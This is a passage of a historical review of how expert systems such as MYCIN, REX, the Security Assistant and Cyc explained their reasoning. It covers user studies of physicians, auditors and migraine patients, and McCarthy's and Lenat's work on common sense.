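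The comparison with human experts supports Wick's claim about quality better than it supports leaving out the program's actual steps. Human experts reconstruct their reasoning partly because they have no complete record of it. An expert system can keep one, so a builder who replaces the recorded steps with plausible connections gives up information that a human expert never had. People can also reconstruct their reasoning incorrectly. An expert who chose a diagnosis out of habit could give a good textbook argument for it and sincerely believe that the argument had been the reason.

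REX's constraints therefore only partly answer the objection. They tie the explanation to the program's conclusion and to facts from the case, but the explanation may still connect those facts to the conclusion in a way the program did not. Stricter constraints would help, but if the explainer had to use every intermediate conclusion in its original order, the result would be close to the trace that Wick and Thompson were trying to improve on.

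Wick also saw an advantage in reconstruction being independent of the trace. People sometimes notice something they had missed when they explain a problem to somebody else. Similarly, if an expert system had learned rules from experience that nobody had fully checked, a separate explainer could try to justify them from other knowledge of the subject, and might discover exceptions. If a rule linked a car's colour to its fuel filter, for example, and the explainer found no connection between them, the system could report the rule to an engineer. An explainer that only repeated the trace could not check rules in this way.

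Wick reports that most participants at a 1993 workshop agreed that explanation was a primary task for an expert system, on the same level as solving the problem. This idea had caused heated discussion at workshops in 1988 and 1990. The participants still thought the program's actual method was useful, particularly for answering questions such as "what if?" and "why not?", but they thought some users could rely on a reconstructed explanation instead. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, REX's developers also intended accurate traces for system designers and reconstructed explanations for end users.

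Dividing explanations by audience is sensible but incomplete. A physician is an end user who may have no interest in repairing the program, but may still have to decide whether to trust it with the next patient. That decision depends partly on how the program reasons.

### Explaining the program or the car

Southwick distinguished between what he called scientific and procedural explanations. A scientific explanation is a hypothesis that accounts for something in the world. If a dog comes in soaking wet, for example, rain outside would explain its condition. A procedural explanation, or explanation of reasoning, describes how somebody arrived at a hypothesis, such as the idea that it was raining.

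The difference is clear in a small logical example adapted from his. Suppose a program contains the following:

P

P → R

R → S

If S is an observation, P is a hypothesis that would explain why S occurred. If S is the program's conclusion, an explanation of the reasoning would report that the program derived S from P using two rules, one from P to R and one from R to S. A deeper explanation might add that P leads to R through an intermediate step, P′. That would make the first rule easier to accept, even if the program had gone directly from P to R.

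Wick drew a similar distinction between "world explanations", such as an account of how the heart works, and "decision explanations", which give the steps behind a solution. Most of the reconstructed explanation in the table is about the car. It is a good world explanation, and the bad rule about blue cars does not make any of it false. But it misleads a driver who takes it as a decision explanation. This mistake is easy to make because REX presents its explanation as a story that moves from data to a conclusion, which resembles a history of the program's reasoning.

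The program could answer much of the objection by presenting the argument as a reason to believe the diagnosis and offering the trace separately. The driver could then check the argument against the car, and an engineer could check the trace against the rules. The program would still need to make clear which was which, since most people would look at the more readable one.

Southwick's own classification does not completely separate the two. He counted the sentence about petrol and the carburettor as a "deep" explanation of reasoning, although it describes the program's reasoning only if the program used a causal model of the car.

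Southwick also accepted that a useful explanation need not be completely true. People want an explanation to fit their own model of a subject, and he gave the example of teaching children about centrifugal force. Physicists don't consider it a true force, but the idea is close to how children already think and explains things they have noticed. This resembles Swartout's white lies but differs from what REX does. Centrifugal force simplifies the physics, while REX's explanation of the blue car gets the mechanics right but misrepresents the program's reasoning. A teacher can correct the physics in a later lesson, but users may not get another chance to learn how the program reached its answer.

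### A separate layer for communication

In *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*, Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues (1998) tried to produce an understandable line of explanation without having a second program solve the problem again. They criticised REX because it had to search for causal chains much like those the expert system had already found. They also thought Explainable Expert Systems burdened developers too much, and developers had been slow to adopt a framework that required extra knowledge for explanation.

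They divided the knowledge behind an explanation into three kinds: the knowledge the expert system needs to reason, a separate layer that represents the subject the way people talk about it, and a text planner's knowledge of how to communicate, such as what to mention first and how to describe things. The expert system fills in the middle layer as it reasons, so the explanation does not need a new search.

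Barzilay and colleagues built this layer for the Security Assistant, a program that advised software engineers on protecting data. The program first looked for defences that would directly prevent a kind of damage. If it found no complete defence, it looked for the attacks that could cause the damage, then for the conditions that made those attacks possible, and then for defences against those conditions. It could repeat this several times.

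In one example, the program recommends "nondiscretionary security measures" at a site called Ramstein to stop somebody from substituting a data file. The printed explanation starts with this recommendation and then gives the reasons for it. The measures prevent illegal local logins, which may enable illegal access. Illegal access may allow somebody to modify the file directly, which may result in substitution. The program searched from the damage toward a defence, but the explanation reverses this order because an engineer first wants to know what to do.

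The middle layer also simplified the relations the program used. In the reasoning rules, "prevent" connected five things: a defence, its location, the damage, the locations where it prevented the damage, and any other damage that would cancel the defence. In the middle layer, which was for communication, "prevent" connected only a defence and the damage. Another relation, between an asset, a location and a likely method of attack, did not appear in this layer. Barzilay and colleagues designed the layer by studying a small set of explanations written for non-experts. They marked some relations as more important than others so that the program could produce shorter or longer texts.

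This design keeps the explanation closer to the program's reasoning than REX does. The expert system supplies the particular defences, attacks and connections as it runs, so the text planner does not have to invent a plausible route between them. The simplification can still leave out something that matters. For example, an engineer may read that a defence prevents some damage without learning that another kind of damage would cancel that defence.

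Fidelity also depends on the developers, who have to add rules that translate the expert system's results into the communication layer. If someone changes the reasoning but not the translation rules, the explanation may no longer match the reasoning. This is less of a problem than with whole sentences written in advance, because the program still fills in the details of each case, but both methods require developers to keep two descriptions consistent.

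Barzilay and colleagues did not intend the layer to imitate the program's reasoning, and this limited the questions it could answer. It could explain why the Security Assistant recommended a defence once the run was over, but it was not well suited to users who interrupted a run to ask why the program needed a piece of information. The researchers hoped to extend it to such questions, which MYCIN could already answer in the 1970s.

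## What did users want from explanations, and what did they gain?

Researchers built explanation facilities for years before they had much evidence about how people used them. According to *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations*, people had assumed since MYCIN that every knowledge-based system needed to explain itself, without a theoretical basis for why users would want explanations. Two members of the MYCIN project had, however, asked physicians about this.

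### What physicians asked for

*An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reports the questionnaire answers of 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had registered for a tutorial on medical computing that Stanford held for physicians in August 1980. The other 61 came from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated local physicians, a response rate of 41 percent. Nearly half of the 146 had no experience with computers.

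In one part of the questionnaire, the physicians marked how strongly they agreed that a consultation program should do each of 15 things. Teach and Shortliffe scored the answers from −2 to +2. The table shows seven of the 15.

| A consultation program should... | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 | 0.80 |
| Be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 | 0.81 |
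| Display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Display common sense | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 | 1.16 |
| Never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 | 1.33 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 | 1.31 |

Explanation ranked first among the 15 demands, and common sense ranked sixth. Physicians disagreed more about common sense, which had the larger standard deviation. A statistical analysis placed both demands in the same group of five, which means that physicians who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too.

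The table's statements about errors set a standard of perfection, so the responses do not show that physicians cared more about explanation than about correct advice. A physician who knows that human consultants make mistakes could reject "never" and still care a great deal about how often a program was wrong. Teach and Shortliffe similarly concluded that physicians would accept a program as good as a human expert. They also wrote that physicians would clearly reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, however accurate it was, but they had not asked anyone to choose between an accurate program that gave no reasons and a less accurate one that did.

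Teach and Shortliffe warned in a footnote that they could not generalise the ratings with certainty to physicians across the country, because nearly everyone they surveyed had some connection with a university. But later in the same chapter they saw no reason to expect very different results from a national survey.

About half the tutorial participants filled in the questionnaire again afterwards. Their average demand had risen from 0.44 to 0.72, but the order of the demands stayed the same. Teach and Shortliffe thought this showed that physicians were serious about what they wanted. The participants had also just listened to 15 researchers describe what such programs might one day do, which could explain the rise.

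A physician who strongly agreed that a program should explain its decisions might have wanted to see the rule it had used, the medical reason for the rule, or only something to say to a colleague who objected. The questionnaire did not distinguish among these. Teach and Shortliffe recommended that a program "justify its advice in terms that are understandable and persuasive" and preferably adapt to the user. Their recommendation covers justification and intelligibility but does not mention fidelity, which Davis had ranked first for the same project a year earlier.

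While working on the survey, Teach noticed how little anyone had published about explanation. He then ran a psychological experiment on how physicians explain their reasoning to one another, which might have shown what kind of explanation they were used to getting. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* describes the experiment's purpose but not its results.

### Reasons that persuaded auditors

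In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) compared three types of explanation, which they called trace, justification and strategy. In a laboratory, 20 practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system that offered all three.

Suppose a program concludes that a company is too optimistic about how much of what they owe its customers will pay. A trace would show that many invoices are more than 90 days overdue and that a rule connects this with the conclusion. A justification would add that customers who are this late often never pay. An explanation of strategy would be that the program checks the largest debts first because mistakes about them matter most.

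Ye and Johnson found that explanations could make the advice more acceptable, and that justification changed the auditors' attitudes most. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument suggests why. It distinguishes a claim, the data that support it, the general principle that connects the two, and the backing for that principle. MYCIN's rule about tetracycline was the principle connecting a child's age to a decision about the drug. The backing is that tetracycline can discolour children's teeth, and a listener who doubts the rule needs to hear that.

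The auditors' change of mind is good evidence about acceptance, though the group had only 20 people. It is much weaker evidence that they gained anything else, because an explanation can move people towards a conclusion whether or not the conclusion is right. The system was also a simulation, so a trace did not have to match the workings of a real expert system to have its effect. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to hold in other fields where decisions depend on judgment, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. Users in these fields are also the least likely to discover that a persuasive reason supported a wrong answer.

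The dissertation *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation* found that whether the system offered justifications affected nearly everything users said about it, even how easy it was to use, which the justifications did not change. People seem to have liked the whole program better once it gave them reasons, so their ratings are a poor guide to how much the reasons helped them with the task.

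### When people looked at explanations

In *Explanations from intelligent systems*, Gregor and Benbasat (1999) reviewed earlier experiments, mostly with the kind of program this report covers. They concluded that explanations mattered to users when something looked anomalous, when they wanted to learn, or when they lacked specific knowledge they needed to help solve the problem. If getting an explanation took too much effort, users went without one.

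The dissertation compared explanations that appeared automatically with ones users had to request, and the difference suggested that even a single keystroke could affect whether someone looked. Wallis and Shortliffe had similarly noticed that MYCIN's users seldom bothered to add a number to WHY. Gregor and Benbasat recommended showing explanations automatically where this would not get in the way, or putting them behind hypertext links. They also wanted explanations to address the case at hand rather than the subject in general.

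These habits matter most for finding errors. The first of four functions of explanation listed by Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) was to let people examine a program's reasoning when something has gone wrong. People need an accurate trace to do that, as the expert did in Davis's debugging session. But if they look mainly when an answer surprises them, they may never check a wrong answer that seems reasonable. A driver who already suspects the fuel filter won't ask why the program diagnosed it, even if the diagnosis was based on the car being blue. That driver would see an explanation that appeared automatically, but it would expose the error only if it showed the actual rule.

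Gregor and Benbasat found in their review that suitably designed explanations had improved users' performance and learning in experiments, as well as their opinion of the system. They thought that explanations with adequate justification, in Toulmin's sense, should also increase trust and agreement. People can trust and agree with a false justification, but its correctness matters for performance and learning.

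### What migraine patients wanted to know

Patients often lack the vocabulary that physicians and auditors share with the specialists whose knowledge goes into their programs, and they also turned out to have different questions. In the early 1990s, Bruce Buchanan and Johanna Moore worked with the anthropologist Diana Forsythe and others at the University of Pittsburgh on a program to explain migraine to patients. Moore and Ohlsson (1992) recall in *Educating Migraine Patients Through On-Line Generation of Medical Explanations* that the team first assumed patients always want to know the physiological mechanism of their disease, but had given up this assumption by then. Patients mostly asked for information they could act on, such as what might trigger a headache, and doctors told the team that they rarely volunteered anything about mechanisms.

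The team learned much of this from Forsythe's fieldwork. *An intelligent interactive system for delivering individualized information to patients* (Buchanan, Moore and colleagues, 1995) reports 70 hours of observation at seven neurology-related sites around Pittsburgh. The observers watched consultations with 78 patients, 29 of whom had headaches, and taped 36 of the visits. They also interviewed four men and eight women with migraine outside the clinic, usually for about an hour. From this they compiled a list of 166 things that migraine sufferers wanted to know.

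Neurologists had assured the team that patients would mainly need textbook information about physiology and the side effects of drugs, and that they would know little about their condition. Both predictions were wrong. Patients knew a great deal about migraine from living with it, but it was a different kind of knowledge from a neurologist's. The team proposed that their concerns came in roughly this order:

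1. Is this something major, such as a stroke or a brain tumour?
2. How does it fit with what I know about my body and my life?
3. What will I have to do about it, and how will it affect my daily routine?
4. Why is it happening to me?
5. What is a migraine, and how does my drug work?

The designers had planned to begin with the question at the bottom. Simpler English would not have solved the problem, because a patient who fears a brain tumour can understand every word about how a drug works and still not learn what she most needs to know.

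Most patients had never asked their doctors the question that troubled them most during a bad attack: "could I die of this?" Tom Ferguson, who had discussed the study with Forsythe, reports this in the Ferguson Report's *Studying Those Who Study Us* (2002), a review of her collected papers. The doctors knew that people do not die of migraines, considered the matter trivial and somehow discouraged questions about it. Several interviewees knew they had survived every previous attack but still feared that the next one might kill them. A facility like MYCIN's, which waited for the user to type WHY, would never have addressed this fear. The Pittsburgh program therefore covered it in the information sheet it wrote for every patient.

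Buchanan and colleagues print part of a sheet for a 36-year-old woman they call Camphor. The sheet says that migraines are very rarely life-threatening, that patients sometimes worry about tumours and strokes, and that her physical examination was normal. It also connects the diagnosis with the nausea and vision changes she had reported, and with the severe headaches of her father, brother and daughter. On the screen she could select "visual symptoms", choose a question about what causes them, and read about a temporary disturbance in the part of the brain that interprets what she sees. The menu's questions came from the fieldwork, as did some of the team's caution about vocabulary. An early prototype had compared "prophylactic" with "abortive" treatments, terms that neurologists used all the time but patients generally did not.

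A doctor or nurse entered Camphor's diagnosis and prescriptions, and the program assembled an argument for migraine from typical features of the disease and Camphor's own answers. It had no record of how the doctor had reached the decision. It resembled REX, except that it reconstructed a case for a person's conclusion instead of a program's. The team included the argument partly to assure patients that the diagnosis was correct, although they also described migraine as hard to diagnose. If the doctor had misdiagnosed a patient with similar symptoms, that patient's sheet might have been just as reassuring. Camphor could learn about migraine from her sheet, but it gave her little help in judging the doctor.

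Sixteen people with headaches tried the program, three of them during a visit to a neurologist. All 16 liked it, 15 said it had told them something new, and 12 had learned something they would not have asked their doctor about. Fifteen called the information useful, but only nine thought the program would help them manage their headaches better. Half found something in it confusing or inappropriate. The team acknowledged that they had measured patients' perceptions, not their health, and the study had no comparison group who read a leaflet or talked to a nurse for the same length of time.

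Patients can also learn the wrong thing from an explanation they find clear. Moore and Ohlsson describe a woman who discovered that red wine triggered her migraines. She later drank a glass without getting a headache and decided she had been wrong. But triggers only make an attack more likely, and they can add up, so wine and chocolate together may cause an attack when neither would alone. Many people expect one cause that works every time. "Red wine gives you migraines" fits that expectation and is easy to remember, but it would leave this woman ready to drop useful advice after one exception. To teach her something that lasts, an explanation would have to start from what she already believes about causes and then correct it. It would also have to be intelligible and medically correct. A report of the program's own reasoning would add nothing, and the early prototype had no diagnostic reasoning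 to report.

Forsythe was more critical of the project than the team's joint paper was. In passages that Ferguson reproduces, she wrote that the builders had systematically left out the possibility that domestic violence lay behind many of the women's migraines, even though the interviews suggested that it did. Four team members who were not physicians had migraines, and they had told her privately about the pain, the fear and how little relief medicine gave them. In meetings they spoke only as professionals and let two physicians who did not get migraines speak for the patients. Because some of the designers were patients themselves, a lack of access to patients does not fully account for the designers' mistaken idea of what needed explaining.

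### Trusting the right advice

Users could like an explanation, learn from it and accept the advice that came with it without getting better at telling good advice from bad. To measure whether users' trust is well placed, an experimenter has to include some wrong advice and count separately how often users accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice.

A made-up example shows why the separate counts matter. Suppose a program gives 100 pieces of advice, and 80 are right. Without an explanation, a user can't tell the right advice from the wrong and accepts 70 percent of each. A persuasive explanation raises this to 90 percent of each.

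| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 56 | 72 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 6 | 2 |
| Good decisions out of 100 | 62 | 74 |

The user makes better decisions with the explanation only by relying more on a program that is usually right, and catches a third as many errors. If the program were right only 40 times out of 100, the same explanation would reduce the number of good decisions from 46 to 42. Decisions can therefore improve on average just because users rely blindly on the program more, and we can't tell this apart from better judgment using either the changes in belief that Ye and Johnson reported or the migraine patients' approval. Researchers are still studying the effects of explanations. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a systematic review of these effects with a framework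 for future studies.

Buchanan and Shortliffe argued that explanations could lead to better-placed trust. In their view, users who see how a program reaches its conclusions in several test cases, and find the process reasonable, will be more willing to trust it in new cases. They added that the program should show that it responds to differences between cases. This is a sensible way to decide whether to rely on a human colleague, but with a program it depends on whether the explanations match the program's actual reasoning. A user who has read five reasonable arguments that the program did not use has learned very little about what it will do with the sixth patient.

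The user must also be able to judge whether the process is reasonable. A student who mistakes the age condition in MYCIN's alcoholism rule for a risk factor may trust the rule for the wrong reason, or distrust it even though it is sound.

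## What did commonsense research ask of programs instead?

MYCIN's alcoholism rule checks the patient's age because small children are not alcoholics. A reader can work this out from everyday knowledge that the program lacked. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, wanted programs to have such knowledge and draw the obvious conclusions from it. He presented this aim at a conference in Teddington, England, in December 1958, well before anyone built expert systems.

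### A trip to the airport

McCarthy (1960), in *Programs with Common Sense*, proposed the Advice Taker, a program that people would improve by telling it things in a formal language, without rewriting its code. He said a program had common sense if it automatically deduced "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" from what people told it and what it already knew.

His example was a man who is sitting at his desk at home and wants to get to the airport. In English, the main premises are roughly these:

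1. The man is at his desk, and the desk and his car are both at home.
2. His home and the airport are both in the county.
3. If one thing is at a second and the second is at a third, then the first is at the third.
4. He can walk between any two places at home. If he is at his car, he can drive it between any two places in the county.
5. After going somewhere, he is there.
6. He wants to be at the airport.

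From these, the program can deduce that he can walk from the desk to the car, that he will then be at the car, and that he can drive from there to the airport. Another premise tells it to start on any sequence of actions that leads to something he wants. It therefore concludes:

do(go(desk, car, walking))

Most people would see at once that the man should walk to his car, and McCarthy wanted to know what a machine would need to reach the same conclusion. Under his definition, a program has common sense if it reaches such conclusions, whether or not it can report how. The Advice Taker could have printed its steps, since it was meant to work by formal deduction, but the definition didn't require this, and a perfect trace wouldn't make up for failing to reach the conclusion.

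*Discussion of the Paper* records that when McCarthy presented the idea, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said it belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". Bar-Hillel objected that a taxi might be cheaper, that the example ignored time, and that "at" was not always transitive, although the third premise required it to be. McCarthy replied that "at" only related a place to a larger place containing it, and that he was using the example to study kinds of reasoning, not to solve a practical travel problem. He added that the logic should be faultless, although nobody could guarantee the premises.

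Bar-Hillel's main objection was harder to answer. A machine with millions of facts in memory would have to find the few that mattered, and he thought this was orders of magnitude harder than the logic problems Newell and Simon had worked on. McCarthy had at least kept down the number of facts. He left out the statement that one can drive from home to the airport, because including one like it for every pair of places would take far more statements than anyone remembers. A hundred places make 4,950 pairs, and one general premise about the county covers them all. But the program can also deduce thousands of useless facts from a general premise, so it still has to find the few that matter.

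People face a similar choice when they explain themselves. Bar-Hillel mentioned more than 20 steps in McCarthy's argument, but a man walking to his car would say only that he had a plane to catch, because his listener already knows the rest.

### MYCIN and the cholera patient

A quarter of a century later, McCarthy (1984) applied his standard to MYCIN in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*. He considered its ability to explain its reasoning to physicians one of its major innovations, but he criticised programs like MYCIN as "brittle". They were hard to extend beyond what their designers had planned, and they usually didn't recognise their own limits.

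If a physician entered into MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were over. *Common Sense Knowledge*, another part of the same lecture, explains that damage to the intestines causes a probably fatal loss of fluids while the antibiotic is working.

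MYCIN could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. It asked many questions about the current patient but could not compare two patients. *Expert Systems and Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1986) says it also did not represent the fact that bacteria grow, reproduce and spread from person to person. If told that the patient was dead, it replied "unrecognized response".

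MYCIN's explanation of its cholera advice could have passed every test described so far. The program could accurately report the rules that led it to choose tetracycline, and its justification, that tetracycline kills the bacteria, is true and understandable to any physician. The patient would still die, because the program lacked the fact that mattered. It also could not detect that its rules did not apply. An explanation facility like XPLAIN's would not have helped unless somebody had given it a model of what cholera does to the body.

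MYCIN's builders had designed it for blood infections and meningitis. Cholera is an infection of the intestines, but MYCIN recognised the words the physician typed, and nothing stopped it from accepting the case and giving advice. It did better, if clumsily, with the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, which researchers came to understand only after MYCIN was finished. It replied "unrecognized response", so at least it gave no bad advice.

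Somebody could have added a rule to MYCIN about replacing fluids, but McCarthy was more concerned that the program did not work out the effects of a treatment. A physician could not ask it what would happen if the patient received penicillin, or when the patient could go home. McCarthy admitted that the cholera case was difficult for any program, because two things happen at once. He called inventing a convenient way to represent what people know about simultaneous events a major unsolved problem.

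He also doubted that production rules were a suitable form for everyday facts. Everyone knows that objects often make a noise when they collide. People can use this fact to make a noise, avoid making one, explain one they heard, or explain why they didn't hear one. A production rule contains the fact only as part of one procedure. MYCIN, for example, could use its tetracycline rule only to rule out the drug.

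McCarthy wrote that MYCIN did reasonably well "provided the user has common sense and understands the program's limitations". A physician with a cholera patient would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea and would look elsewhere for instructions. McCarthy had asked experts whether it would be all right to sell MYCIN on cassettes to doctors with microcomputers. Some said yes, if somebody kept it up to date, while others thought it was not close to usable because it couldn't detect when a case was beyond its limits. He suspected that the second opinion partly reflected programmers' habit of thinking their users are idiots.

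In the questions after the lecture, printed at the end of *Common Sense Reasoning*, an audience member proposed that at least two of the program, the physician and the patient needed common sense. McCarthy answered that the physician was supposed to supply it, and conceded that it was not clear whether MYCIN needed any. The user then has to notice when a case is beyond the program's knowledge, and an accurate account of the program's rules gives little help with that. Gregor and Benbasat found that explanations mattered to users when something looked anomalous. But a physician who didn't already know how cholera kills would see nothing anomalous in a recommendation of an antibiotic for a bacterial infection.

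### Pouring a kettle into a cup

Much of what people know about the physical world is not in the form that physicists use. McCarthy pointed out that if he spilled the glass of water on his podium, everyone in the room would know that the glass would break in a fraction of a second and that the water would not splash even ten feet. Nobody would work this out from the equations of fluid flow, because they would lack the measurements and the time, and they would need everyday knowledge anyway to understand what the equations were about.

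Patrick Hayes, another artificial intelligence researcher, proposed in his 1978 "Naive Physics Manifesto" to write this knowledge down in logic. *Naive Physics. Gestures of Intuition* quotes his aim to formalise "a large part of ordinary everyday knowledge of the physical world". The theory was to cover space, substances, forces, movement and manufactured objects, with many closely connected statements about each. Ontolog Forum's *Commonsense and Explanation (Preliminary Synthesis)* (2019) calls the proposal influential and says that a lot of later work followed its spirit, if not its exact programme.

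Suppose somebody pours a full kettle into an empty cup. A simplified theory might describe a cup as a solid object that surrounds a space on every side but the top. Liquid in the space stays there unless it comes over the rim, and the cup is full when the amount of liquid equals the cup's capacity. One statement would then be:

amount(kettle) > capacity(cup) → the cup overflows

Other statements would be that liquid with nothing under it falls and that liquid on a table makes the table wet. These statements, and the fact that a full kettle holds more than a cup, imply that the table will get wet. The theory needs only the fact that the kettle's volume is larger than the cup's, not its volume in litres.

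People already believe each of these statements, so the argument is easy to follow. It is also a justification, provided the statements are true. But it doesn't report any program's reasoning, and Hayes deliberately left writing programs for later. Without a program, there is no trace for an explanation to match, so a researcher could spend years on naive physics without addressing the question that Davis had put first.

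Ideas that people find natural can also be wrong. A theory of liquids that included only what people expect might rule out siphons, in which a liquid climbs over the side of a container before running down. A program with that theory would give clear explanations but occasionally make bad predictions.

Later researchers often took one small area at a time. In *Commonsense Reasoning about Containers using Radically Incomplete Information*, Davis and Marcus developed a set of logical statements about containers and their contents. They showed that these statements were enough to justify a number of inferences people make when they know very little about the exact shapes or amounts. This result doesn't explain how a program or a person would find those inferences quickly.

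### Writing down what nobody says

A program that could reason about one everyday subject, such as kettles, would still lack knowledge of others, such as weddings or wages. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1986) complained that no one knew how to make a general database of common sense that any program could use. He wanted it to cover such things as moving objects around, what people know about their families, and buying and selling.

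Two years earlier, Douglas Lenat had started trying to build one at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation in Austin, Texas. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) presented the project, Cyc, as a remedy for the brittleness of software and the amount of labour needed to build it. Lenat (1995) recalled that he and Mary Shepherd knew they had little chance of success but saw no alternative to trying.

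*Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006), a paper from Lenat's company Cycorp, illustrates brittleness with two older examples. In one, a program approves a car loan for an 18-year-old applicant who has held the same job for 20 years. In the other, a program for skin diseases diagnoses measles after a user tells it about a 1969 Chevrolet with reddish-brown spots on its body. A MYCIN-style facility could have explained this diagnosis with complete accuracy by listing the user's answers about the spots, but only someone who knew that the answers described a car would have seen the error.

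Lenat's team set out to record what writers leave unsaid because they expect readers to know it. Readers told that President Lincoln was assassinated know that he was not President two months later and that his killer was on the same continent. The team thought that a program could not learn such things from books, because books seldom state them and understanding a book already requires common sense. People therefore had to enter the knowledge by hand.

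Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe how ontologists, who specialise in organising knowledge, collected commonsense knowledge. An ontologist would look for places in a text where the reader had to fill something in. For example, in "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" must refer to the horse, but if "head" is replaced with "roof", "its" refers to the barn. The ontologist would note that horses have heads and barns don't, then look for the most general statement that was still usually true, such as that animals have heads.

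A general statement could replace many particular ones, as with McCarthy's premise about driving in the county. Cyc would have needed around 100 million separate rules to state that no moose is a mouse, and the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Instead, the team gave it the biologists' classification of species and one rule, which is to assume that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other.

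Most of these statements have exceptions, so Cyc treats them as true by default and weighs the arguments for and against a conclusion. Suppose Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, but in Lenat and Marcus's example most residents of Vitoria speak mainly Basque. Cyc finds both arguments and ranks the second higher because it is more specific. It can also show the losing argument, so a user who knows that Fred moved to Vitoria last week can see that this argument may be better in his case.

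### Microtheories and the marathon

A store of millions of statements will eventually contradict itself. Panton and colleagues give the example of a father who tells his child that Dracula is a vampire and then that vampires don't exist. Both statements are right, one about fiction and the other about the real world. Cyc therefore puts each statement in a microtheory, a named context whose statements must be consistent with one another but not with those in other contexts. Lenat and Marcus counted about 10,000 named microtheories in 2023. Cyc can list several Jedi in the context of *Star Wars* and reply in the real-world context that there are none.

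A microtheory also records the assumptions its contents share. One microtheory contains the statement that fluorine is a gas, on the assumption that temperature and pressure are normal for the Earth's surface. This partly answers McCarthy's criticism, because the program has a record of when its knowledge applies. But people must still write down the right assumptions and choose the right contexts. foxvog, formerly an ontological architect at Cycorp, explains that users create a context for their own project and select the theories and data it should draw on. If a user left out a theory about fluid loss, Cyc could recommend tetracycline, as MYCIN did.

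Cyc's best-known demonstration is its answer to the question "Can the Earth run a marathon?" No source is likely to state the answer, and a program with only a list of marathon runners could report only that the Earth was not on it. Cyc answers no because the Earth is inanimate and inanimate objects can't run marathons. According to Ontolog Forum, the knowledge of what running a marathon requires comes from a microtheory about sport. Cyc keeps the argument as a justification chain, which records the facts, rules and methods of inference it used.

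The two standards seem to agree here. The argument follows the program's steps, and most adults would give the same argument if a child asked. SHRDLU's explanations worked for a similar reason, since people already understood the program's goals in moving the blocks. Cyc's makers were trying to give a program the premises people use, for a much larger world than a table of toy blocks.

### Faithful chains and tedious ones

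The agreement is less complete in longer arguments. In another of Lenat and Marcus's examples, a person sees their daughter take her first step, and the question is whether the person is smiling. The program needs six everyday premises:

- People love their children.
- A daughter is one of her parent's children.
- A first step is a significant accomplishment.
- Someone who sees an event knows who did what.
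- It makes people happy to learn that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
- People smile when something makes them happy.

Every premise is easy to understand, but anyone who recited all six in answer to "Why is she smiling?" would sound very odd. Lenat and Marcus observe that some of Cyc's knowledge is so basic that it would be "confusing or insulting" to state it to another person. This is awkward for Cyc because it explains itself by showing its chains of inference, which consist largely of such knowledge. The MYCIN team had left out rules that were true by definition, but Cyc would have to leave out nearly everything, and what it should keep depends on why the person asked. Lenat and Marcus accept this in principle, since they want explanations to account for what the user already knows.

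The explanation in the smiling example also departs slightly from the program's reasoning. The method they describe assumes that the person is not smiling and reasons until it reaches a contradiction. Their answer to "Why?" leaves out this assumption and starts with the daughter being one of the person's children. Few readers would miss the assumption, but omitting it makes the line of explanation tidier than the line of reasoning, even in this short example.

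Cyc's explanations can depart further from what the program did because it uses over 1,100 special reasoners, which are fast methods for particular kinds of problem. General theorem proving was hopelessly slow over so much knowledge. Lenat reports that the general theorem prover had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, so the team quietly switched it off about ten years before the paper. If asked whether Austin is in the Milky Way, Cyc can look up the answer in one step, because one of the special reasoners has already worked out and stored all such relations. An explanation could report that lookup, which is what happened during the run, or it could give the chain from Austin to Texas to the Earth and on to the galaxy. The chain is much more informative. Like XPLAIN's reason for checking calcium, it explains why the program has the answer already, though the program didn't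 work through it during this run.

According to Lenat and Marcus, Cyc produces "a complete, auditable, step-by-step trace" of its reasoning, with the source of every fact and rule. Its explanations can therefore be highly faithful to its reasoning at the level of the knowledge it used. Cyc turns its logic into English with templates and joins the steps into a paragraph that Lenat and Marcus describe as readable but "somewhat stilted". Panton and colleagues had earlier described two styles of output, one terse but potentially ambiguous and the other more precise but potentially wordy.

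Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. As an illustration, if each step had a 99 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, all hundred would be right only about 37 percent of the time (0.99^100). Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains of usually true statements can lead to errors. To find a wrong step, a person would have to check a hundred sentences, nearly all of which look obviously true.

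The Cyc team had its own evidence that people do not think in these chains. When Cyc got the right answers in a new application but took too long, the team showed its reasoning to human experts and asked how they avoided the cumbersome steps. The team often turned their answers into a new special reasoner. Clancey had noticed physicians taking similar shortcuts. Each new reasoner makes the program work more like an expert, but with fewer of the explicit steps that a beginner could follow.

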